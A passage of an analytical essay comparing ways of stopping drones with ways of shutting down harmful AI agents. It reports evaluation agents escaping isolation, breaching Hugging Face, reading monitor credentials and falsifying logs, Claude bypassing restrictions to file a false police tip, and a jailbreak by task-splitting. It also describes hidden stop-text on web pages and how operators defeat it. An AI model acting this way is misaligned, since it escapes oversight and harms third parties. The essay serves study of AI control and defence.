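The larger claims don't fit events on the rest of the front. OSW reports that in the same week Russian forces captured Shakhove after months of fighting and advanced towards Sloviansk, which would be surprising if their command had collapsed. Russia was also able to launch 408 drones in a single attack on 7 February, presumably because most of its long-range drones had never carried Starlink.

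Kolomychenko expected inefficiency, "but not the collapse of command systems". The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already weakening long-range strikes but was unlikely to stop those closer to the front. The claim about long-range strikes is the best supported, because those drones could not have flown so far under a pilot's control without the link. Even that effect might not last, since Russia was sending replacement satellite terminals to the front by 9 February.

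### What registration cost Ukrainian users

The whitelist also cut off Ukrainians who had not yet registered. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico, according to TWZ, that some unregistered military terminals had lost their connection. The ministry updated the list only once a day, and in Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*, Fedorov advises anyone whose terminal was still not working to wait. A day's wait could do much more harm to a unit under attack than to a business.

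Beskrestnov, the adviser responsible for the issue, said the cutoff caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had managed to register. He is not a neutral witness, but few reports contradict him. Ukraine had many terminals to register. Euronews reports that the country had received over 50,000, and Kolomychenko writes of hundreds of thousands.

Registered users still depended on SpaceX. On 14 October 2026, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), Ukrainian drones using Starshield, SpaceX's military service, began losing their connections above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again the day after. Officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) said the order to limit the service came from the White House. Similar limits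 returned within weeks, and Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reports that they were disrupting Ukraine's interception of Russian drones.

The October limits are stronger evidence for the second premise than the February ones, because someone changed the behaviour of drones across a whole front on successive days without touching any of them. The October limits also show that being on the whitelist guarantees little.

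### Refusing service by default

DJI's tools had to identify misuse, so a hostile drone that they missed kept flying. SpaceX's whitelist cut off unregistered terminals without evidence against any particular one, so it also stopped Russian terminals that nobody had noticed. Honest users who had not registered were wrongly cut off too, but they had every reason to come forward and get the mistake corrected. When DJI offered to ground its drones in Ukraine, it had no list of friendly drones to exempt.

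A provider that uses a whitelist still has to keep the wrong people off it. Kolomychenko reports efforts to recruit Ukrainian citizens to activate smuggled terminals for Russian troops. A terminal registered this way works like any other until somebody notices how it is being used, so the provider still has to detect misuse, but only among approved users.

AI developers could use the same approach for their riskiest capabilities. A whitelist for network scanning, for instance, would let a security firm prove its identity once and then work normally, while all other requests fail. Small firms and independent researchers would probably find this harder than large companies with compliance departments.

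It would also be harder to run than the Ukrainian list. Ukraine's government could vouch for its own soldiers, but no single body can say which of the world's security researchers are honest, and an honest firm can have a dishonest employee. I expect such a list would work best for a small number of capabilities that few customers need, and would become an expensive formality if a developer applied it to everything.

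### Levers over a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can also act against an agent that is already running. Each measure stops something different and leaves something else running.

| Lever | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference (running the model to produce output) for one session | All further reasoning by that agent | Ordinary programs the agent has already started |
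| Suspend the account | Every session under that account | Other accounts belonging to the same operator |
| Revoke credentials | Access to services that check those credentials | Access through credentials the agent found elsewhere |
| Withdraw tools | Browsing, running code or whatever else the developer supplied | The model's answers, and tools the operator supplies |
| Withdraw the model | Every agent that relies on the developer to run it, including honest customers' agents | Agents running on other models |

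In each case the developer's own servers stop responding, so nothing like a jammer has to reach the agent. The narrower measures spare honest customers, but they work only if the developer has correctly identified everything the agent is using. To withdraw the model, the developer needs to know much less, but doing so damages its business much more, so a company will usually try something narrower first.

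### Ten days to investigate an espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a misuse case from detection to ban. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by operators it later judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. They were using Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

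The operators had told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic says their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

The ten-day figure therefore covers the investigation, and the first bans came sooner. The figure excludes the time before detection, when the successful break-ins may already have happened. Banning an account is quick, but it alerts the operator, and a developer that bans the first account it finds may lose sight of the others. Anthropic had to weigh that risk against letting the attack continue.

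The case gives the second premise limited support. Anthropic could block the group's known accounts, but it could not undo the break-ins or stop the same people from signing up again under other names.

### OpenAI's shutdown of its own agents

The rogue agents in the Hugging Face incident were several models undergoing internal evaluation at OpenAI, not a deployed product. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, with reduced safeguards, and most of the trouble came from a research model it never intended to release. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass their tests.

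About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board that week, and 700 of them joined the attack. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an outside inquiry by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

The technical report by OpenAI makes it possible to measure how long detection and stopping took.

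| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | 54 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required | 22 days before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take the compromised service offline and revoke agents' credentials | 14 days before |
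| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | 12 days before |
| 11 July | Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers | 8 days before |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raises the alert that leads to the shutdown | – |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs | 5 hours 34 minutes after |
| 23 July | Staff report all workloads using the model family shut down | 4 days after |
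| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model | 6 days after |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, that it had since identified | 10 days after |

Most of the delay came before anybody tried to stop the model. OpenAI had its first sign of trouble 46 days before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the people who saw it did not handle the later response. On 27 June the responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and let it continue. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report as saying that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

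The response on 5 July is a useful test of the narrower measures. OpenAI revoked credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had compromised, then ran the same kind of evaluation again, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Revoking an agent's credentials does little if the agent is good at finding new ones and still has the same reason to look.

Even in the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's own monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the system monitoring it. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, one agent completed its original challenge.

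More surprisingly, OpenAI took ten days from the alert to shut down the last known checkpoint, even though it owned the model and controlled the systems it ran on. Staff had already reported on 23 July that the whole family was shut down. A developer can switch off only the copies it knows about, so before an emergency starts it needs an accurate list of where every version is running.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion independently and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer, and did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face's investigation had found one of OpenAI's hostnames. An identifier like the one Chan and colleagues proposed, which lists a contact who can shut the agent down, might have saved several days if the escaped agents still carried it.

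The shutdown worked once OpenAI carried it out, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to stop responders from ending their runs. That is encouraging, but the incident can't show what would happen if an agent resisted. These agents were trying to pass a test, and staying switched on was at most a means of passing it.

The incident is also a poor guide to how OpenAI's products would behave. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The delays may be a better guide. Stopping a product cuts off paying customers rather than inconveniencing a few researchers, so staff who hesitated to stop an internal test in June would have had more reason to hesitate.

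### Pausing unless the alert is false

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. Automated monitors examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of a detection, so the whole process could take an hour.

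Pausing within an hour of the 12:03 alert on 19 July would have been fast enough, because the agents did not read the stored secrets until 14:43. The rule would have made a larger difference on 27 June. The responders that day knew the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm and would have had to pause under the new rule. Like the Starlink whitelist, the rule makes stopping the default and requires evidence before service continues.

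The rule has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and every alert that staff can't resolve in time will interrupt work that may be harmless. The rule applies to OpenAI's research, where the company itself supplies the computing power and absorbs the delays. Customers whose agents stopped for every unresolved alert might move to a developer with a looser rule.

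OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but while studying the incident in detail, OpenAI had tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. The outside investigators did not check the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

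Monitoring of agents can also be unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found AI analysis of the agents' activity "often missing key details" or simply wrong. The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. All the examples they saw were easy-to-spot trials, and OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Axios reports that in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

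A day's warning would have been much less than OpenAI had. Its staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and decided not to act on it. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure and is probably the more valuable of the two changes.

### Actions that finish before anyone can stop them

Some harmful actions are too brief for a cutoff to help. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

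In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A break-in that lasts for days produces alerts and a victim who complains, but a single false form looks like any other, and nobody at Anthropic had an obvious reason to look for it.

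A faster shutdown would not have helped here, because submitting a form takes seconds and the agent had finished long before anyone could have paged an engineer. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents the action but makes the tests less realistic. OpenAI offers its coding customers a less drastic safeguard, a second model that reviews some actions before the agent carries them out. However, it reviews only actions that need elevated permissions, and filling in a public web form might not require them.

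## Stopping a system its maker can no longer reach

SpaceX could cut off Russian drones because they were using its network. Most drones don't depend on their maker like this, and neither does an AI agent that runs on downloaded weights. The second premise, that the maker can stop its own system, is weakest here. When the maker can't reach a system, someone else has to stop it from outside, as police and armies have done with many drones. The equivalent methods for AI agents are less developed, and most need help from companies that had no part in making the model.

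### Jamming the control link

A jammer broadcasts noise on the pilot's radio frequencies so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the commands. The drone's next action depends on how it was programmed to respond to a lost link.

Jammers are popular partly because the small ones are cheap by military standards. *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024), a survey of drone defences and the ways around them, reports that the US Air Force bought hand-held jammers in 2017 for about $30,000 each. Each can protect a small area from a single drone. Larger systems, which also intercept enemy communications, often cost a few million dollars. Pilots can resist jamming by transmitting with more power or by hopping between frequencies.

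Fibre-optic drones are immune to radio jamming because their commands travel along a cable that unwinds as the drone flies. The drone has to carry the whole spool, which limits its range and payload (dekoder, *Glasfaser-Drohne*, 2026). Despite these limits, Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

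Russia also flies cable-guided drones. According to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), Serhiy Beskrestnov said on 19 November that Russian forces had stepped up their use of cable-guided Molniyas, a cheap model they had once steered through Starlink. The drones fly at about 50 metres and are hard to detect. Ukraine has responded by attacking the cable. Chapple's *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire") describes a fence-like device that snags and cuts it, though this can work only if the drone drags its cable across the fence.

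An autonomous drone doesn't need commands in flight, because it follows a stored route or finds its target with its own camera. The Cipher Brief cites Russia's Orlan-10, whose autonomous features helped it get past Ukrainian countermeasures. Kallenborn and Plichta point out that many such drones still receive occasional instructions from a person, which a jammer can block. A drone on a one-way attack may not need any instructions.

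### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites. A spoofer transmits imitations of those signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. If a drone is on course but its receiver places it east of its route, it will turn west to correct the error. A skilled defender can use this to lead the drone away from its target.

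Spoofing works especially well against drones that fly between stored satellite-navigation points, so an autonomous drone that is unaffected by radio jamming may be quite easy to spoof. A drone that doesn't use satellite navigation is immune. Others can detect spoofing by comparing positions from several sources, such as GPS, its Russian equivalent and onboard motion sensors. If the positions disagree sharply, at least one source is wrong. A drone can also find its position by matching its camera images to stored satellite images.

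That last solution creates a new weakness, because a drone that relies less on radio relies more on what it sees, and other people can tamper with that. Kallenborn and Plichta recall that hackers used small stickers on a road to trick a Tesla's autopilot into steering into the oncoming lane. They suggest that somebody could paint a tank on the side of a school bus to make an autonomous drone attack it. AI agents have the same problem to a greater degree, because strangers wrote much of what they read.

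### Taking over the link

To take over a drone, the defender first identifies its radio signal and protocol. The defender then transmits commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's, shuts the real pilot out, and lands the drone somewhere safe. This works on many consumer drones because they send data unencrypted or do little to check who is giving the commands. It doesn't work on a drone with no radio link, and it works on a drone with proper authentication only if the defender finds another flaw.

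The FBI has used this method near the World Cup stadium in Inglewood, California. In *Government Playing a Dangerous Game With Drone Cybersecurity*, Jay Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that it is dangerous for the authorities to rely on it, because a flaw that lets the police take over a drone also lets a criminal do it. If an agency finds such a flaw and doesn't tell the manufacturer, every drone running the same software stays open to hijacking.

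The flaws also have commercial value. D-Fend Solutions, which sells takeover equipment, loses part of its product whenever a manufacturer fixes a flaw that the equipment exploits. Stanley wonders whether drone security has remained so poor because some people in authority prefer it that way. He offers no direct evidence, and he thinks it unlikely that manufacturers are currently building in secret backdoors, because so many people would have to coordinate and keep quiet. But there is an incentive to leave flaws unfixed, even if nobody has acted on it. When he represented the ACLU on a federal aviation committee in 2023, Stanley recommended requiring anyone who discovers a flaw to tell the manufacturer immediately. He also recommended that the government ban backdoors.

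Defenders of takeover usually reply that an intact landing is safer than a crash. D-Fend advertises "safe landings and controlled outcomes", and Stanley himself rules out shooting, lasers and heavy jamming above a crowd. The disagreement is over whom to protect, because a takeover protects the stadium crowd that afternoon but relies on a flaw that puts every owner of the same model at risk for as long as it remains. The reply is strong for a single match but weaker as a case for relying on such flaws permanently, especially since a careful attacker can avoid the models known to have them.

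If a manufacturer offered the police an official way to land its drones, protected by a secret key, it would have no reason to leave flaws unfixed. But the key would be very valuable to criminals, and a hostile owner could try to remove the feature, as Coptersafe's customers did with DJI's geofences.

### Bringing the drone down by force

Physical force works on fibre-optic and autonomous drones as well as ordinary ones because it doesn't depend on a software flaw or a radio link, but reaching the drone is difficult.

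A net has to hit the drone at close range, whether somebody fires it from the ground or another drone carries it up. An interceptor drone can go further, but it has to be faster than its target and needs guidance to reach it. If it depends on a radio or satellite link, it shares the weakness of the drones it pursues, as Ukraine found when the Starshield limits disrupted its interceptions.

A laser has to stay on the drone for up to several seconds to do serious damage. It can't reach over the horizon, and fog, dust and smoke weaken the beam. The lasers that armies mount on vehicles are typically 30 to 50 kilowatts and can blind a camera from further away than they can burn through the airframe. The US Air Force is researching spray-on coatings that would absorb some of the laser's energy.

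High-powered microwaves damage the drone's electronics. Their beam is wider than a laser's, so one weapon can hit several drones flying close together, but spreading the energy also shortens the range. Shielding helps protect a drone, although a given material may block only a narrow band of frequencies. Some of the equipment is also cumbersome; THOR, an American microwave weapon, takes three hours to set up.

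Shaan Shaikh told The Cipher Brief that he would choose a physical interceptor, such as a missile, for one large drone, and lasers or microwaves for many small ones because they cost less per shot. All these methods can drop a drone on whoever is underneath, so they suit a battlefield better than a city. Their great advantage is that the defender doesn't need to know who made the drone or how its software works. AI agents have no close equivalent, because the defender first has to find out which computers the agent is running on.

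### How common unreachable models are

A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

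IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures from two of the companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so the developers have no account to suspend.

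The three companies' answers are good evidence about their own use of Chinese technology, since they had little reason to exaggerate it to Congress. But three companies can't show how common such models are across the economy, and the committees' chairmen are arguing for a position. They headed their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), with the claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

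The chairmen also compare these AI models with DJI's drones, which became widely used in American industry before the government moved to restrict new foreign drone models in December 2025. They think AI will be harder to remove. Somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system.

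The comparison is about dependence on China, which is a different problem from stopping a harmful agent. Although Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's assistant, Airbnb can, and presumably would if the assistant started harming its guests. Open weights make a shutdown harder mainly when the person running the model doesn't want one or has lost control of the model.

The committees give an example of that kind of operator. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have stopped the attack.

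Open-weight models are also becoming more dangerous. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack programs on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The developer has some reason to overstate the threat from a Chinese competitor, but the US government's standards institute also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The committees say that removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

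### Matching the methods to AI agents

Most methods that work against drones have a rough counterpart for agents. The pairings below are new, and some are looser than others.

| Against a drone | Against an agent | Which agents escape |
|---|---|---|
| Jam the control link | Withdraw credentials, network access or rented machines | Those with other credentials or their own hardware |
| Send false navigation signals | Put text on web pages that makes the agent halt | Those that never read the text, or that have instructions to ignore it |
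| Take over the link | Exploit a flaw in the agent's software, or a halt command that its developer trained into it | Those whose operator has removed the flaw or the command |
| Burn out the electronics | Disable the chips or cut the power | Those with copies on other machines |
| Send an interceptor drone | Send a specialised AI to find and delete the agent | Those that can outfight it |

Training a halt command into a model raises Stanley's objection again. A developer could try to train an open-weight model to stop whenever it reads a secret phrase. But anyone who learned the phrase could stop every honest agent built on that model, and a hostile operator could retrain the model to ignore it. The command would probably work best against operators who didn't know about it, so the developer would have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in its own product.

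### Web pages that tell hostile agents to stop

Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent*, proposed defending websites with text that is hidden from human visitors but visible to agents that read the page's code. The text is meant to trigger the safety training of the agent's model. They tested it on agents collecting personal data, writing divisive content or hacking a website. The text stopped more than 80 per cent of these agents, including ones built on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lee and Park reported that it had little effect on honest agents.

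The results looked much worse in a rewritten version of the paper, which added a third researcher and a larger test. For *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) wrote 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of misuse and used standard tricks to get models to accept them. They ran the agents on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and on a version of Qwen 3.5 without its safety training. The defensive text was on the second web page each agent visited.

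Lee and colleagues' main halt rate excludes agents that refused the harmful task before they reached the text. If 40 of 100 agents refused at the start and 30 of the other 60 halted as soon as they read the text, the rate would be 50 per cent. The researchers compared four texts and also gave each one to agents doing 250 honest tasks.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate for hostile agents | Honest tasks completed |
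|---|---|---|
| No text | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, which an automated search had found | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| An order to stop, written to look like an instruction to the agent | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning citing laws on computer misuse | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised against a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

To produce AutoGuard, researchers had an AI model propose texts and tested them on agents attempting harmful tasks. A second stage of the search picked the text that worked best across many agents. The search favoured wording that led an agent to judge its task illegitimate, whereas a plain order to stop applies to every task. This may be why AutoGuard let more agents with legitimate tasks keep working than a plain order did, although it still reduced their successes by almost three-quarters.

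Results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard halted 98 per cent of the agents that used Grok-4.3 and could read images. Across all four texts, the average halt rate was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Gemma 4. AutoGuard still halted 39 per cent of the agents running the modified Qwen, which had its safety training removed, while the legal warning halted almost none. Lee and colleagues think that removing the training changes how a model treats its user's requests but leaves it inclined to follow instructions it finds on a page.

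The most damaging result came when operators anticipated the defence and instructed their agents to ignore any order to stop that they found on a page. AutoGuard's halt rate then fell to 16 per cent and the direct order's to 8 per cent. A criminal who has heard of the technique can get this protection by adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions, which is much easier than fitting a drone with a spool of cable.

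Agents would probably halt even less often on real websites, because the test guaranteed that they would read the text. An agent that sees only screenshots might never see hidden text, and others might never visit the page that contains it. The researchers ran each combination once and tested the honest tasks only on GPT-5.2. They also measured whether agents halted, which is not quite the same as whether they did harm.

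Few shops could accept AutoGuard on every page. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting it to places where misuse does the most damage, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. A decoy server might be better, because a text that halts every agent would disturb hardly anyone there. However, it would protect the real servers only from agents that found the decoy first.

More fundamentally, the method relies on models obeying text written by strangers. Attackers exploit the same weakness to hijack legitimate agents, and developers are trying to fix it. Website owners' defence, like D-Fend's, would become less effective as the products it targets become more secure. Lee and colleagues regard the hidden text as a temporary substitute for an authenticated channel through which sites could set rules that agents must follow. The developer of a hosted model could build in support for such a channel,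 but the operator of an open-weight model could remove it.

### Withdrawing credentials and rented machines

An agent running on downloaded weights still uses other companies' services, such as email, banking and cloud computing. Any of these companies can cut it off without asking the developer or knowing which model is involved. For example, the Qwen models Airbnb uses run on servers in the United States, so whoever operates those servers can stop them, even though Qwen's developer, Alibaba, can't.

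MuleSoft says of its Agent Kill Switch that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", according to Axios. The claim is plausible for credentials that MuleSoft's own system checks, but it can't apply to a password the agent has stolen elsewhere. In July, revoking credentials did not keep OpenAI's agents offline for long.

Cloud companies have a stronger position because they can switch off the machine an agent runs on, whereas an agent that is still running can look for new passwords. Most criminals would also have to rent the hardware to run a highly capable open-weight model. But a cloud company can see who is paying and how much computing they use more easily than it can see what an agent is doing, so it will usually need a complaint from a victim or a tip from a company that has spotted the agent elsewhere. It may also host only part of the system. Axios points out that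 powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off.

### Chips that need a licence to run

If cloud companies can't be relied on to find a harmful agent, the control could be built into the chips instead. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid "operating licence". Like the Starlink whitelist, this would refuse service by default. If owners had to renew the licence regularly, the issuer could stop a chip by refusing to renew it. This would work on any model, open-weight or not, and nobody would have to reach the agent over a network it might have compromised.

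Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but the think tank says they would need hardening against skilled attempts to bypass them. The owner of a chip, like the owner of a geofenced drone, can take as long as they like to tamper with it. The think tank also says the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip. Chips already in use would lack the mechanism unless it could be added later, so the control would take years to become effective.

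Nobody has adopted the proposal as law. The US Congress is considering the more modest Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Verification could require chips to send signals that reveal their location, or it could only require owners to allow inspections or sign a statement.

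The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes the leading chipmaker Nvidia, has called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia was expanding its own tracking and its restrictions on foreign sales.

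Knowing where chips are would give a government that wanted to shut down an agent a better idea of which buildings the agent could be in. But it doesn't stop the agent from using the chips, and a chip in an approved data centre can run a harmful agent as easily as a smuggled one can.

### Three worldwide options

An agent that has already spread around the world might escape every measure described so far. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered an extreme case in which a rogue AI threatened the survival of the US government or of large numbers of people. He examined three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and found serious problems with all three.

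A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would use the same principle as a microwave weapon, but on a much larger scale. A nuclear warhead explodes high above the ground, and the pulse creates sudden voltages in electronics below. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre conductor, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded.

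Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war. The AI might use shielded machines and backups to recover sooner than people could recover from losing their electricity, in which case the attack would have helped it.

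The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer thinks the most practical target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. However, other servers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would still work for about a day after the root servers went down. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

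The other ways of shutting down the internet are harder. The largest network providers could stop announcing the routes that direct traffic to them, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the network would mean cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet.

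The third option is to send specialised AI programs after the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Others would find and delete it. These could have whole data centres to themselves, which might be a decisive advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. But a program free enough to beat a rogue AI might be hard for people to control, and a tightly controlled one might lose. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the alternatives, but highly speculative.

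He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, and says these would probably work better wherever the authorities could identify specific targets. His study is therefore good evidence that worldwide measures are a poor substitute for knowing where an agent is running, but much weaker evidence that a rogue agent would be unstoppable.

### Finding out whose agent it is

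RAND also tested how officials might respond to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times starting in spring 2025, in which players took the roles of senior national security officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

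Before they knew this, the players disagreed about how to respond because they had different suspects in mind. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as one against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so Smith and colleagues identify attribution, finding out who was behind the attack, as a central need.

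The exercise was built around this uncertainty, so the players unsurprisingly found it important. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere, rather than current or former officials, also filled about two-thirds of the 50 places. The finding is still persuasive because the responses conflict, and the players could see this without special technical assumptions.

The players also wanted to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could. It would need to know which systems were in use and coordinate quickly with the companies, some of them abroad, that made and ran them. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and similar machines, and two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights. In all four runs, the players wanted a way to counterattack the rogue agents but were unsure what it should be.

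Some of their preferred measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. For the other measures, they thought the government would need outside help to analyse the agents, because most people with the right expertise work for AI companies. A developer that can't stop a downloaded copy of its model could still help with this analysis. If investigators captured the weights, the developer could probably tell them whether the model was one of its own and what it could do. Identifying the model wouldn't settle who had launched the agents, and a Chinese open-weight model, for example, would be weak evidence that China was responsible, since anyone could have downloaded it.

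## What the success rates measure

Most of the tools described so far stop some drones or agents and miss others. The third premise is that they succeed often enough to matter, and testing this requires data. Ukraine's air force publishes the most detailed data for drones, with daily reports of how many Russia launched and how many Ukraine stopped. AI developers publish much less, and their most common figure, the number of accounts they banned, doesn't measure how much misuse they miss.

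### Interception rate and leakage

The interception rate is the share of launched drones that defenders report as shot down or suppressed. Leakage is the number that get past them:

leakage = launches × (1 − interception rate)

In October 2025 Russia launched 5,312 drones at Ukraine, which shot down or suppressed 4,242 of them, according to Espreso's *Ukraine's air defense rates hit new low as Russian strikes intensify* (2025). The interception rate was just under 80 per cent, and 1,070 drones got through. A rate of 90 per cent would have roughly halved that number, to about 531.

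Leakage also depends on the number of launches, which the attacker controls. If Russia had launched twice as many drones, the air force could have reported the same success rate while about 2,140 got past. An operator can copy an AI agent much faster than a factory can build a drone, so numbers matter at least as much for agents.

Leakage is the natural measure for harms that add up, such as fraud. If a single success would be a disaster, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more. When a defence stops each attempt independently with probability r, that chance is 1 − rⁿ for n attempts. Ten attempts against an 80 per cent defence give the attacker an 89 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A 99 per cent defence cuts this to about 10 per cent, but a hundred attempts raise it to 63 per cent.

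Neither calculation allows for how much damage each drone does. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X*, estimates that the drones Ukraine failed to intercept in October 2025 carried about 32,000 kilograms of explosive. Russia fired only 108 ballistic missiles that month, but Ukraine stopped just around 15 per cent of them, and the rest carried 41,200 kilograms. A developer would get a similarly misleading total by giving equal weight to a spam agent and an agent breaking into a power company.

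### What the Ukrainian figures count

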